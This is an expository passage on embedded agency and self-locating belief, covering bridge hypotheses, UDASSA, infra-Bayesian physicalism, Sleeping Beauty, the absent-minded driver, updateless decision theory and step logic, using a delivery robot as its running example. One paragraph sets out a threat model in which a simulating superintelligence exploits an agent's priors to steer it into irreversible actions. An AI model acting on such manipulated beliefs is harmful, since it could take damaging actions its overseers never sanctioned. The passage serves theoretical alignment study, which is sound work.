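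Removing the limits altogether leads to a similar failure. AIXI's hypotheses are environments whose probabilities an algorithm can approach from below. Meulemans and colleagues point out that AIXI itself is not computable even in this weak sense, so its hypotheses do not include an environment that contains another AIXI agent. In a variant that Wyeth and Hutter call joint AIXI, the agent also predicts its own actions, but this does not locate the agent in the world either. Each hypothesis still produces a single string of actions and percepts, and the agent assumes that the string is its own.

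### Bridge hypotheses

Suppose the delivery robot has a perfect simulation of its building, down to the charges on thousands of chips. To compare the simulation with its data, which are pixel values, the robot also needs a bridge hypothesis, which links an agent's inner experiences or data to physical events in its world-model. An example is "pixel 1 is bright when the charge on this part of this chip is above a certain level". Rob Bensinger of MIRI introduced the term. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher in decision theory, describes the underlying problem as a type mismatch between mental and physical descriptions. Programmers face a similar mismatch when they try to compare a number with a piece of text.

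Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, explained in an interview (Filan 2022, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*) that for an agent like AIXI, the laws of physics are a valid hypothesis only once they are combined with a translation into observations. The laws may be short and elegant, but the translation from quantum fields to camera pixels is extremely complicated.

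A bridge also needs a time index. Suppose the robot's camera writes its image to chip C on Monday, and a technician replaces both the camera and the chip on Wednesday. Let $s_t$ be the physical state of the building at time $t$ and $o_t$ the robot's observation. A fixed bridge is a single function $b$ with $o_t=b(s_t)$, such as "the image is the pattern on chip C". This bridge is correct on Monday and Tuesday. On Thursday chip C is in a bin, so the bridge predicts a blank image while the robot sees a corridor. If the robot keeps the fixed bridge, it has to conclude that its model of physics is wrong, even though that model is correct.

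The correct bridge is a series of functions, $o_t=b_t(s_t)$. The robot could store them as a table of dated entries, adding one for each repair. Or it could use a rule that starts from chip C on Monday and follows whatever takes over its job. *UDASSA*, a wiki page on a theory of self-location, suggests specifying one moment of a person's life and following their consciousness from there. Such a rule is shorter than a table, but it needs a criterion for what counts as the same agent after a change. Soares warns that the boundary between agent and environment can shift over time.

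Even with a perfect table of dated entries, the robot still has the professor's problem, because it can use Thursday's entry only if it believes that today is Thursday. If it restarts after a long shutdown with no record of the date, it has to test its physics, its bridge and its belief about the time against the same camera image.

### The cost of a location

Under a simplicity weighting, every part of a hypothesis costs bits, including the part that specifies where and when to read the data:

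$$\text{length}\approx \ell(\text{laws})+\ell(\text{initial state})+\ell(\text{where and when})+\ell(\text{how to read the data}).$$

Suppose the laws and the initial state produce a history of $2^{60}$ moments, and the agent's data stream starts at one of them. Picking out that moment takes a 60-bit number, so the hypothesis is 60 bits longer and its weight is smaller by a factor of $2^{60}$, or about $10^{18}$. The universe is less than $2^{59}$ seconds old, so 59 bits would be enough to pick out any second since the Big Bang.

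Describing an arbitrary moment takes close to 60 bits, but a few moments have much shorter descriptions. Moment number $2^{59}$, for example, is a one followed by 59 zeros in binary, which a short program can print. Fewer than $2^{50}$ bit strings are shorter than 50 bits, so fewer than one moment in 1,024 can have a description that short.

This penalty cancels when the agent compares two worlds with the same number of moments, but not when one world has $2^{60}$ moments and the other has $2^{40}$. The larger world then starts with a disadvantage of 20 bits, a factor of about a million, only because it has more moments at which the agent could be.

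The 60 bits may still matter, even though a camera delivers far more than that in a second and a hypothesis that correctly predicts 60 bits gains a factor of $2^{60}$ over guessing by coin flips. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, discuss the objection that this is very little data, applying it to the whole bridge, and give several reasons why it does not settle the matter. For practical learning algorithms, learning time can grow much faster than description length. For example, if an agent has to guess a password of $n$ digits and finds out only whether each guess was right, its learning time grows at least as fast as $2^n$. Also, once the data have eliminated the obviously bad hypotheses, the rest all predict fairly well, and evidence that separates them may come slowly.

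In their most worrying case, a superintelligent agent in another, hypothetical universe simulates our agent's surroundings and makes the simulated data stream very easy to locate. If the bridge for the simulation is 60 bits shorter than the true one and everything else is equal, our agent will favour the simulation by a factor of $2^{60}$. No camera data can correct this as long as the simulation matches reality. The simulator could then make the simulation diverge from reality when it wants our agent to do something irreversible.

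### UDASSA

Solomonoff's method counts the bits needed to specify a location once, at the start of the data stream, and then reads on from there. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed a theory that counts them separately for every moment. *UD + ASSA* (Finney, 2005) gave the theory its name, which stands for "universal distribution" plus "absolute self-selection assumption" and is now usually written UDASSA.

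The programmer Hal Finney explains both parts in *Summary of UDASSA*. An observer-moment is a stretch of experience so short that no perceptible change happens in it. If we write an observer-moment as a bit string $x$, the universal distribution gives it the weight

$$m(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x}2^{-\ell(p)}\approx 2^{-K(x)},$$

where the sum covers every program $p$ that outputs $x$ on a universal machine $U$, and $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest such program. The absolute self-selection assumption is that you should regard your present observer-moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, and in UDASSA those with more weight are more likely to be yours.

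Finney suspects that for observers like us, most of the weight comes from programs with two parts. One part creates a universe in which observers evolve, and the other finds the observer-moment in it and outputs it. Suppose the first part has length $\ell(W)$, the universe has $N$ equally expensive locations, and $x$ occurs at $k$ of them. Each location costs $\log_2 N$ bits, so

$$m(x)\approx 2^{-\ell(W)}\cdot k\cdot 2^{-\log_2 N}=2^{-\ell(W)}\cdot\frac{k}{N}.$$

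This is the weight of the universe times the fraction of it that the observer-moment takes up. Finney (2005), in *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, credits this calculation to Dai.

If the robot sees the cleaners and knows that they come at 10:00 and 14:00, the timetable doesn't determine which time it is. UDASSA does determine how the robot should divide its confidence between the two moments, based on how many bits it takes to locate each one. This works even in a universe that lasts forever, where confidence can't be divided equally among the infinitely many moments. Nearly all the later moments have longer and longer descriptions, so they get less and less weight, and the total stays finite.

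However, description length has little to do with how often one is right. Suppose that 14:00 takes three more bits to specify than 10:00, so the robot is 8:1 confident that it is 10:00. Each time the robot sees the cleaners, somebody offers it a bet that pays 1 euro at 10:00 and loses 3 euros at 14:00. The robot calculates an expected gain of $\frac{8}{9}\cdot 1-\frac{1}{9}\cdot 3=\frac{5}{9}$ of a euro and accepts. But it sees the cleaners at both times every day, so it loses 2 euros a day. A related worry, from the wiki page, is that as you walk around, some of your moments become easier to locate than others, though nothing about them feels more real.

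The three bits are also partly arbitrary, because every universal machine defines its own distribution. Any two of these distributions agree up to a constant factor, but Finney worries that this is not enough, since one machine might make heads more likely than tails and another the reverse. He hopes that one machine will eventually turn out to be the natural choice, but admits that this may sound unlikely.

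Finney also thinks that the theory fits badly with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe splits at every quantum event. Locating an observer then means specifying every branch that leads to them, which takes an enormous number of bits. But a single world with truly random events has the same problem, because the program that creates it must contain every random outcome. Finney recognizes this and infers that if many-worlds is false, quantum randomness must come from a short pseudo-random number generator, which is a large claim about physics to base on a rule for weighting hypotheses.

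Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, gives up the theory. Besides the choice of machine, Dai objects that the universal distribution gives no weight to anything non-computable. An AI built on it could never come to believe in such things, whatever it observed. The companion message, which Dai reposted in *UDT2 and against UD+ASSA*, attacks the self-selection assumption with a thought experiment. A mad scientist has uploaded you into a computer and rolls a fair ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, he makes 90 more copies of you. All copies then guess whether it landed on 0, and he will support your family if the guess is right. Counting copies, the probability that you are in a world with a 0 is

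$$\frac{0.1\times 91}{0.1\times 91+0.9\times 1}=0.91.$$

Dai would still guess that it was not 0, because that guess helps the family in nine worlds out of ten. The number of copies doesn't affect the family, so Dai concludes that we should weigh the outcomes we care about without using a probability of being at a particular observer-moment.

One reader replied that 0.91 may still be the right probability but is not the one to bet with, since the scientist pays once per world and not once per copy. Another doubted that UDASSA implies 0.91, because picking out one of 91 copies takes about 6.5 extra bits, which would cancel the effect of the copying and bring the probability back to 0.1. In Finney's summary, however, even exact copies add weight. The answer depends on how the shortest programs locate an observer. If they use a position in the universe, more copies mean more positions and more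 weight. If they first find the group of copies and then pick one, a fixed weight is divided among the copies.

Finney acknowledges that UDASSA also has a problem with the passage of time. If you are an observer-moment, it is unclear when you are that moment, and whether you are first one moment and then another. The theory gives each moment a weight but has no rule connecting one moment to the next.

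### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

In UDASSA, the universe comes with a program that extracts one observer's data from it. Kosoy and Appel try to do without such a program. They object to the complexity of bridges and to the special role that agents like AIXI give their own data. Suppose somebody throws a towel over such an agent's camera. "All pixels are black" is a simple event in the language of the agent's data, so adding "and when that happens, a constant of nature changes" to a hypothesis takes only a few more bits. The agent therefore takes this possibility seriously. In the language of physics, one dark camera among trillions of objects is a complicated event, so a law that mentioned it would get almost no weight.

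The alternative, infra-Bayesian physicalism, describes the world from outside, and the agent looks for itself in that description. The agent knows its own source code and searches each hypothetical universe for places where that code is running. If a given universe is real, the agent should expect to observe the inputs the code receives there.

To do this, the theory needs a definition of "running". It has three ingredients:

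- A computational universe $\gamma$ assigns a result to every program that the agent cares about. The agent has not run all these programs, so it is uncertain which $\gamma$ is correct.
- A physical universe $\varphi$ is a complete description of everything that happens. Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, explicitly calls it timeless.
- A set $\alpha$ contains every computational universe that is compatible with the physical facts.

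A hypothesis is a joint belief about $\gamma$ and $\varphi$. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform extends this hypothesis to a belief about $\alpha$. A program is running if all members of $\alpha$ agree on its result. Ogren's example is the product 7 × 9. If $\alpha$ contains one universe in which the answer is 16 and another in which it is 42, then nothing physical depends on the answer. In that case, nobody has worked it out, typed it into a calculator, or even arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

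Suppose that a single program outputs 0 or 1, and that a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and with probability 0.2 if it is 1. The distance between the two distributions is $0.9-0.2=0.7$, and Kosoy and Appel prove that, under the definition, the probability that the program is not running is at most $1-0.7=0.3$. This bound is 1 if the lamp behaves the same way for both outputs, so the program may not be running at all, and 0 if the lamp shows the output perfectly, so the program is certainly running.

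The uncertainty about the program is essential, because if the agent used ordinary probabilities, the bridge transform would imply that more or less every program is always running. The theory therefore uses infra-Bayesianism, in which an agent has a set of probability distributions and chooses the action whose worst case across the set is best. Kosoy and Appel developed this approach for agents whose true environment is not among their exact hypotheses, as is true of Soares's inductor.

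A robot that looks for its program instead of its chip can still find itself after repairs. When the technician replaces the camera, the same code keeps running on the new camera's input, so the robot needs no new bridge. A software update can still cause a problem, because the old code may no longer run anywhere. Kosoy and Appel assume that the agent has access to its own source code and leave uncertainty about it to future work.

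Kosoy thinks the strongest objection to the 2021 version is that it allows only preferences under which more computation is never worse. The bridge transform can show that a program is running but can never rule it out, since a closer look at the world might always reveal further computations. An agent that disliked some computation would therefore have to assume, as the worst case, that the computation was running no matter what the agent did. Under this restriction, a selfish agent must always treat death as the worst outcome and can never count an extra copy of itself as a harm. Human preferences don't fit this restriction, because people can imagine lives worse than death.

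Ogren removes the restriction with a new version of the transform, which starts from the possibilities in which the fewest programs run. Kosoy and Appel had considered this type of fix and expected it to interfere with learning. More detailed knowledge of the world should only narrow an agent's conclusions, but under such a fix, that knowledge can bring back a computation the agent had already ruled out.

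The theory also changes what it means to find one's moment. The agent's code takes a history of past actions and observations and returns an action. Kosoy notes that it matters whether a copy of the agent sees something, but not where the copy is when it does, and that space and time are the wrong parameters for the agent's preferences. If the robot has exactly the same history in memory at 10:00 and at 14:00, its code performs one computation that occurs twice, so the robot chooses a single action for both occasions. The theory gives it no probability that it is now 14:00. Kosoy and Appel suggest that an agent may need an additional theory to predict which of several copies' experiences it will have.

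## Updating beliefs without knowing what time it is

If the delivery robot is to have a probability that it is now 14:00, it needs a rule for changing that probability as time passes. The standard rule for changing probabilities is conditioning, also called conditionalization. An agent that learns $E$ and nothing else replaces its old probability for any claim $X$ with its old probability for $X$ given $E$:

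$$P_{\text{new}}(X)=P_{\text{old}}(X\mid E)=\frac{P_{\text{old}}(X\wedge E)}{P_{\text{old}}(E)}.$$

This works for dated claims, such as "the lift is out of service at 14:00", but not for claims about the present.

### Certain at noon

If $P_{\text{old}}(X)=1$, then $X\wedge E$ is as probable as $E$, so the fraction equals 1. Conditioning therefore never lowers a probability of 1. Suppose the robot hears a radio time signal at noon and becomes certain that it is 12:00. A minute later it should be certain that it is 12:01. But if it conditions on anything it thought possible at noon, it stays certain that it is 12:00. If it conditions on "my clock now reads 12:01", which had probability zero at noon, the fraction is 0/0.

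Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, uses a case like this against Lewis's view that very little changes when an agent assigns probabilities to centred worlds instead of worlds. If an agent has to give up a certainty about the lift, it was wrong or has forgotten something. But the robot has to give up its certainty that it is noon even though it was right and has forgotten nothing. Being slightly less than certain would not help, because if the robot is 99.9 per cent confident that it is noon and then learns nothing for a minute, conditioning leaves its confidence unchanged.

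A robot that knows one minute has passed can move all its probabilities forward by a minute, so that the probability it gave to 12:00 now goes to 12:01. It can then condition on anything else it has learned. The difficulty is knowing how much time has passed. Schwarz reports in *Belief update* that there is wide agreement that conditioning is the wrong rule for self-locating beliefs, but no agreement on what should replace it. Many philosophers think that no rule connects an agent's earlier self-locating beliefs with its later ones, and that only its current evidence matters.

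### A clock that may have missed a tick

After the noon signal, the robot parks facing a blank wall. Its only evidence about the time is a counter that should advance once a minute. At 12:05 a large motor starts elsewhere in the building, and on one day in five the drop in voltage makes the counter miss that tick, leaving it a minute behind for the rest of the day. The robot knows all of this but can't detect the voltage drop. If we treat each minute as a single moment, the readings are as follows.

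| True time | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 | 12:10 | 12:11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading on a good day (4 in 5) | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 | 12:10 | 12:11 |
| Reading on a bad day (1 in 5) | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:09 | 12:10 |

When the counter reads 12:10, the actual time is 12:10 on a good day and 12:11 on a bad one, so the robot should be 80 per cent confident that it is 12:10. If the robot had only moved its noon belief forward by one minute per tick, it would be certain that the time was 12:10, and it would be wrong one day in five.

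A reading of 12:04 is harder to interpret. The clock shows it once on a good day but twice on a bad day, at 12:04 and 12:05. The robot could be at any of these three moments, and the fault rate alone isn't enough to determine how it should divide its confidence among them.

### Synchronous and asynchronous systems

*Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (Halpern, 2018) analyses such cases with a framework from computer science for reasoning about distributed systems. A run $r$ is one possible complete history of the system. A point $(r,m)$ is a run together with a time $m$, much like a centred world without a marked individual. The agent's local state at a point contains all the information the agent has there. We write $(r,m)\sim(r',m')$ if the agent has the same local state at both points and so cannot tell them apart.

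A system is synchronous for an agent if

$$(r,m)\sim(r',m')\ \text{ implies }\ m=m'.$$

In a synchronous system, the agent can always tell the time from its local state. The robot's system is asynchronous because the same reading can occur at different times.

Halpern argues that problems of this type come mainly from asynchrony rather than from imperfect recall, as economists had thought. An agent has perfect recall if its current local state determines the whole sequence of local states it has been through, ignoring consecutive repeats. The robot meets this condition because at 12:05 on a bad day it still remembers everything it remembered at 12:04, though it hasn't noticed that a minute has passed.

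If a system is synchronous and the agent has perfect recall, the agent's probabilities for whole runs change by conditioning. In an asynchronous system, one also needs a way to get from probabilities of runs to probabilities of points. Halpern compares two:

- The Halpern–Tuttle rule, from a 1993 paper with Mark Tuttle, rules out the runs in which the current local state never occurs and rescales the rest. It leaves open how to divide a run's probability among its indistinguishable points, though one can divide it equally.
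- Elga's rule, named after the philosopher Adam Elga, gives every indistinguishable point the full probability of its run and then rescales all the points together.

If the current local state occurs $n_r$ times in run $r$, the two rules give that run the probabilities

$$P_{\text{HT}}(r)=\frac{P(r)}{\sum_{r'}P(r')},\qquad P_{\text{Elga}}(r)=\frac{n_r\,P(r)}{\sum_{r'}n_{r'}P(r')},$$

where the sums cover the runs in which the local state occurs at all. When the counter reads 12:04, the Halpern–Tuttle rule leaves the probability of a bad day at ⅕. Elga's rule raises it to

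$$\frac{2\times 0.2}{1\times 0.8+2\times 0.2}=\frac13.$$

With an equal split, the probability that it is already 12:05 is 1/10 under the Halpern–Tuttle rule and 1/6 under Elga's.

The rules agree whenever the local state occurs equally often in every remaining run, as with a reading of 12:10. They also agree about a prisoner whose cell has two clocks set an hour apart. He knows that exactly one is right and considers each equally likely to be the right one. A fair coin toss determined whether his light would go out at midnight. The clocks now read 11:30 and 12:30, and the light is on. This rules out one of the four equally likely runs, the one in which the later clock is right and the light was set to go out. Without having forgotten anything, he lowers his probability that the later clock is right from ½ to ⅓.

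The best-known case in which the rules disagree is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Elga (2000) brought to philosophers' attention in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. Researchers put you to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake you once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes you forget each waking. When you wake, how confident should you be that the coin landed heads? Your local state occurs once in the heads run and twice in the tails run, so the Halpern–Tuttle rule gives ½ and Elga's rule gives $\tfrac{0.5}{0.5+2\times0.5}=\tfrac13$. Elga defends ⅓, and Lewis (2001) defends ½ in reply.

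Both numbers are correct frequencies, one of days and the other of minutes. In five typical days, one day is bad. The robot's counter reads 12:04 for six minutes in total over those days, and two of those minutes, or one in three, fall on the bad day. In a synchronous system, counting days and counting minutes would give the same answer.

Halpern favours the Halpern–Tuttle rule because, when agents have perfect recall, the probabilities they assign to runs change in a way consistent with conditioning, even in asynchronous systems. Under Elga's rule, the robot's confidence that the day is bad rises from ⅕ to ⅓ when the counter reaches 12:04 and drops back to ⅕ when it reaches 12:05. This happens every day, and the robot can predict it at noon.

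Halpern also considers a coin that lands heads with probability 0.99, with 9,900 wakings if it lands tails. Under Elga's rule, you wake 99 per cent confident of tails, although you were almost certain of heads beforehand. This sounds absurd for a coin, but less so for a faulty counter. Suppose a robot's counter sticks at 12:04 one time in a hundred, and stays stuck for 9,900 minutes. It is then stuck for about 99 per cent of the minutes at which it shows 12:04. If the robot followed the Halpern–Tuttle rule, it would be 99 per cent confident at each of those minutes that its counter was working.

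### Three repairs

Meacham's rules determine an agent's beliefs afresh at every moment from its current evidence and its hypothetical priors, which are the probabilities it should have if it had no evidence at all. The rules don't use the agent's earlier beliefs, so a time that it ruled out at noon can become possible again at 12:01.

There are two ways to update beliefs over centred worlds. Centred conditionalization removes every centred world that conflicts with the evidence and rescales the probabilities of all the others together. Compartmentalized conditionalization, which Meacham defends, first rescales the probabilities of the worlds that remain and then divides each world's probability among its remaining centres. The two rules differ on whether an agent should change its confidence in a world after ruling out a moment in it but not the world itself. Suppose two worlds are equally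 likely, each has two equally likely moments, and the agent rules out one moment in the first world. Centred conditionalization lowers the probability of that world to ⅓, while compartmentalized conditionalization keeps it at ½.

Meacham's main objection to centred conditionalization is that it allows beliefs to change for no reason. When the counter reads 12:09, the robot's probabilities depend on its priors for being at 12:09 on a good day and at 12:10 on a bad one. A minute later they depend on its priors for two different moments, and nothing in the rule connects the two pairs. The robot's confidence that the day is bad could therefore go from 20 to 90 per cent when the counter simply advances by a minute. An added principle linking the priors of successive moments could prevent this, but compartmentalized conditionalization keeps the probabilities of worlds steady without one.

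Compartmentalized conditionalization still needs priors to divide a world's probability among indistinguishable moments, but Meacham thinks people are rarely in worlds with more than one such moment. Suppose you looked at the clock at 6 p.m. and are now unsure whether it is 7:00 or 7:05. In one case 60 minutes passed between your looking and your wondering, and in the other 65 minutes did. The two possibilities are therefore different worlds, not two moments in one world, and conditioning can handle your uncertainty about which is yours. The robot's uncertainty at a reading of 12:10 works the same way. This is a good argument about people, whose memories and sensations change constantly, but it is weaker for machines, because a program restarted from the same saved state can be in exactly the same local state many times.

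Titelbaum (2008), in *The Relevance of Self-Locating Beliefs*, keeps the agent's earlier probabilities as an input but limits when it may condition on new information. Olga wakes to find her clock blinking "6 a.m.", which means that it reset during the night. She is certain that it is no more than a few hours off. She goes back to sleep and wakes again to see it blinking "2 p.m." How confident should she be that it is now afternoon? She cannot condition on "the clock now reads 2 p.m.", because when she first woke she was certain that this was false. Titelbaum's method has three steps:

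1. Remove every claim whose truth depends on when one makes it. "It is afternoon the second time Olga wakes" can stay, but "it is now afternoon" has to go.
2. Condition in the remaining language, provided that the agent has not lost any certainties there.
3. Translate back, using a timeless description that the agent is certain picks out the present. For Olga this is "the second time Olga wakes".

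Her confidence that it is now afternoon should therefore equal her earlier confidence that her second waking would be in the afternoon, conditional on the clock reading 2 p.m. at that waking. Similarly, the robot can work out at noon that when its counter reads 12:10, the time will be 12:10 with probability ⅘. Once it sees that reading, it identifies "now" with "the minute when the counter reads 12:10" and correctly assigns probability ⅘ to the time being 12:10.

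At a reading of 12:04 the translation fails, because on a bad day two different minutes fit the description. Titelbaum thinks rationality still constrains what to believe in such cases. He argues that Sleeping Beauty should lower her confidence in heads when she wakes, even though she has learned only about her own position. If that is right, the robot should presumably become more than 20 per cent confident of a bad day. Meacham's rule allows no such change as long as every world remains possible.

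Sarah Moss, in *Updating as Communication* (2012), treats updating as communication from an agent's earlier self to its later self. The agent first forms hypothetical probabilities from what it recalls of its earlier self's beliefs, then adjusts them for new information. The robot recalls that it was 12:00 when it heard the signal. To form a belief about the present time from this, it also needs an opinion about how much time has passed. When the counter reads 12:10, the fault rate implies that ten minutes have passed with probability ⅘ and eleven with probability ⅕. When it reads 12:04, four or five minutes have passed, and their probabilities depend on the same choice between counting days and counting minutes.

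| Rule | What it takes as input | Probability that it is 12:10 when the counter reads 12:10 | Probability of a bad day when the counter reads 12:04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compartmentalized conditionalization (Meacham) | Fixed priors and current evidence | ⅘ | ⅕ |
| Centred conditionalization | The same, with priors in which each minute has its day's weight | ⅘ | ⅓ |
| Titelbaum's method | Earlier probabilities and a timeless description of the present | ⅘ | None from the counter reading alone |
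| Moss's method | Recalled probabilities, new evidence and an opinion about the time elapsed | ⅘ | Depends on that opinion |

The choice of rule therefore hardly matters for ordinary lost time. A designer could also avoid the hard case by making sure the robot's local state never repeats, for example by adding a second counter that doesn't share the first one's faults.

### The absent-minded driver

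In Sleeping Beauty, your beliefs on waking do not affect how often you wake. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a case in which the agent's choice affects where it is likely to be. A man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), the second leads home (payoff 4), and if he passes both, he has to spend the night at a motel (payoff 1). The two intersections look alike, and when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

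He therefore has to follow the same plan at both. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. But he can do better by choosing at random. Let $p$ be the probability that he continues at any intersection he reaches. His expected payoff is

$$0\cdot(1-p)+4\cdot p(1-p)+1\cdot p^2=4p-3p^2.$$

The derivative is $4-6p$, so the best plan is $p=\tfrac23$, with an expected payoff of $\tfrac43$.

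Now he sets off with this plan and reaches an intersection. On every trip he reaches the first intersection, and on two trips in three he also reaches the second. Counting by visits, as Elga's rule does, the probability $\alpha$ that he is at the first is

$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+\frac23}=\frac35.$$

Suppose he reconsiders and looks for the best probability $q$ of continuing from here on. If he is at the first intersection he expects $4q-3q^2$, as before. If he is at the second he expects $q+4(1-q)=4-3q$. So he maximises

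$$\tfrac35(4q-3q^2)+\tfrac25(4-3q),$$

which is highest at $q=\tfrac13$. By this calculation, keeping to the plan is worth 1.6 and switching to $q=\tfrac13$ is worth 1.8. Yet if he had chosen $\tfrac13$ in the bar, his expected payoff would have been only 1 instead of $\tfrac43$. His preferences haven't changed, and he knew all along that he would reach an intersection.

If the driver keeps reconsidering, his probability of continuing converges on $\tfrac49$ instead of returning to $\tfrac23$. A driver who continues with probability $\tfrac13$ is at the first intersection on three visits out of four, and the same calculation then gives $\tfrac12$. The next rounds give $\tfrac5{12}$ and $\tfrac{11}{24}$. Piccione and Rubinstein show that $\tfrac49$ is the only plan he would have no reason to change on the road, but its expected payoff is $\tfrac{32}{27}$, or about 1.19, which is worse than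 that of the original plan. Counting by trips instead of visits doesn't remove the conflict, because the original plan then gives $\alpha=\tfrac23$, for which the best $q$ is $\tfrac5{12}$.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that the considerations in the bar and on the road differ but do not conflict. At an intersection, the driver controls only what he does there. If there is another intersection, he will decide or has already decided what to do at it separately, so he should treat his behaviour there as fixed. Suppose he expects to continue with probability $\tfrac23$ at the other one:

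- If he exits now, he gets 0 at the first intersection and 4 at the second, so he expects $\tfrac35\cdot0+\tfrac25\cdot4=\tfrac85$.
- If he continues now from the first, he expects $\tfrac13\cdot4+\tfrac23\cdot1=2$. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. So he expects $\tfrac35\cdot2+\tfrac25\cdot1=\tfrac85$.

The two are equal, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. *The Forgetful Passenger*, a companion paper, restates the conclusion that the best decision when planning is also the best decision on the road.

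According to the reply, the mistake in the calculation that led to $q=\tfrac13$ is that the driver assumed his new choice would apply at both intersections but kept the probability of being at the first that he had worked out from the old plan. If his choices at the two intersections change together, then changing them also changes how often he reaches the second.

However, the reply works only if he counts by visits. If he counts by trips, with $\alpha=\tfrac23$, continuing is worth $\tfrac53$ and exiting is worth $\tfrac43$, so he would abandon the plan and always continue. Counting by trips, as Halpern and Tuttle do, fits better with conditioning but does worse here. The driver also needs to remember his plan, because being indifferent between exiting and continuing gives him no reason to continue two times in three. Piccione and Rubinstein find it plausible that he should treat his other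 choice as fixed, and also that he should expect to repeat whatever he does now, but they don't think either assumption is right in every case.

### Choosing a policy in advance

Wei Dai's updateless decision theory has no separate calculation on the road. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai describes an agent as a program that receives a string $X$, containing all its memories and sensory data, and returns a string $Y$, its decision. The agent doesn't use $X$ to revise its beliefs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes a later version of the theory as a formula. Before looking at its input, the agent evaluates every mapping $f$ from possible inputs to outputs:

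$$EU(f)=\sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E).$$

Here $E$ is a possible course of events, $M(f,E)$ is its probability if the agent follows $f$, and $U(E)$ is its utility. The agent picks the mapping $f^*$ with the highest value and, when $X$ arrives, returns $f^*(X)$.

One motive for the theory is that agents that update can make choices they would have wanted to prevent beforehand. As LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out, such agents have an incentive to modify themselves, which is risky. In the driver's case, the input is the same at both intersections, so if we allow random choices, a mapping assigns that input a single probability $p$ of continuing. The mapping's expected utility is $4p-3p^2$, which is highest at $p=\tfrac23$, so he continues with that probability. He never needs $\alpha$, so it doesn't matter whether he should count by visits or by trips.

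The robot with the faulty counter benefits in the same way. Suppose that whenever its counter reads 12:04, it can send a signal that earns 1 euro if the time is 12:04 and costs 7 euros if it is 12:05. Sending the signal leaves no trace in its memory. If the robot always sends it, it earns 1 euro on a good day and loses 6 on a bad one. Its expected value is $0.8\cdot1-0.2\cdot6=-0.4$ euros a day, so it should not send the signal. But if the robot uses the Halpern–Tuttle rule with an equal split, it assigns probability 1/10 to the time being 12:05, expects $0.9\cdot1-0.1\cdot7=0.2$ euros from each signal, and sends it.

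Elga's rule gives the right decision about the signal, but it can go wrong when a payoff counts only once per history, as in Dai's case of the 90 extra copies. If the robot can bet once a day that the day is bad, winning 3 euros if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong, it accepts because Elga's rule gives a probability of ⅓. Yet the policy of betting loses an average of 0.2 euros a day. A defender of either rule can correct the calculation by keeping track of which choices and payoffs go together. An updateless agent does this automatically, because it adds up the results of its policy over a whole run.

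So an agent can choose well without assigning any probability to its being 12:05, but it still needs information about the time. The policy "when the clock reads 12:00, go to the meeting" would get Perry's professor to leave on time without any further belief about what time it is now. But if his input is the same at 11:00 and at noon, he will do the same thing at both times under any policy. A policy like this is also timeless, since it pairs clock readings with actions. It leads to action at the right moment only because the professor applies it to the input he has at that moment.

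To evaluate policies, the agent also has to know how its inputs relate to the time in each possible history. The robot's calculation, for example, used the fact that a reading of 12:04 occurs once on a good day and twice on a bad day. The updateless agent needs this knowledge in $M$ before it starts. It faces the same difficulties as naturalized induction in finding an agent's data in a model of the world. When the agent evaluates policies, the theory therefore moves the problem of knowing the present time from the agent's current beliefs into its prior.

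The theory leaves out the time the agent spends choosing. Even with ten-bit inputs and two possible actions, there are $2^{1024}$ mappings, so no physical agent can compare them all before its first input arrives. McAllister notes that an agent which remembers $f^*$ never needs to calculate expected utility again, but a realistic agent has to do much of that calculation later. One commenter on *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a post about self-locating beliefs and decision theory, suggests that an agent may not want to commit to a specific policy now, because its future self may have more computing power and so come closer to the best decision. It could commit to being updateless and work out the details later.

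An agent that works out its policy later has to do so while the world changes. Its answer may be right for a moment that has already passed, as with the robot that took six minutes to match what it saw against its timetable. The agent could include the calculation in its model and choose a policy for how long to think, but to follow that policy it would have to notice when to stop.

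## A logic in which the current time changes as the agent reasons

An agent can notice that it should stop thinking only if it keeps track of how much time has passed as it reasons. Ordinary formal logic doesn't represent the time it takes to find a proof. A formula that follows from the axioms counts as a theorem even before anyone has proved it. *Reasoning Situated in Time I* (Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis, 1990) describes an alternative called step logic, in which each step of inference takes one unit of time and the agent's belief about the current time changes with each step. Later versions are called active logic.

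### The final tray

Suppose an agent believes $A$, "if $A$ then $B$" and "if $B$ then $C$". A logician normally asks whether $C$ follows, and it does. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis compare this approach to looking at a "final tray" into which the theorems drop one by one. The logician sees which theorems end up in the tray, but not when or how each one got there.

If the tray stands for an agent's beliefs, the agent believes every consequence of its beliefs at once. For example, an agent that knew the rules of chess would already know how to play a perfect game. Also, every formula follows from a contradiction in classical logic, so an agent with one pair of contradictory beliefs would believe everything. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis call this the swamping problem. An agent that thinks while its world changes will often find that an old belief contradicts a new observation, and it needs to be able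 to keep reasoning when this happens.

Several earlier logics modeled limited reasoners by giving them fewer theorems, but the agent still got all of them instantly. In *Memory, Reason, and Time*, Elgot-Drapkin, Miller and Perlis (1991) doubt that an autonomous reasoner ever reaches a final set of conclusions, because it keeps observing things and changing its mind.

### Three predicates and seven rules

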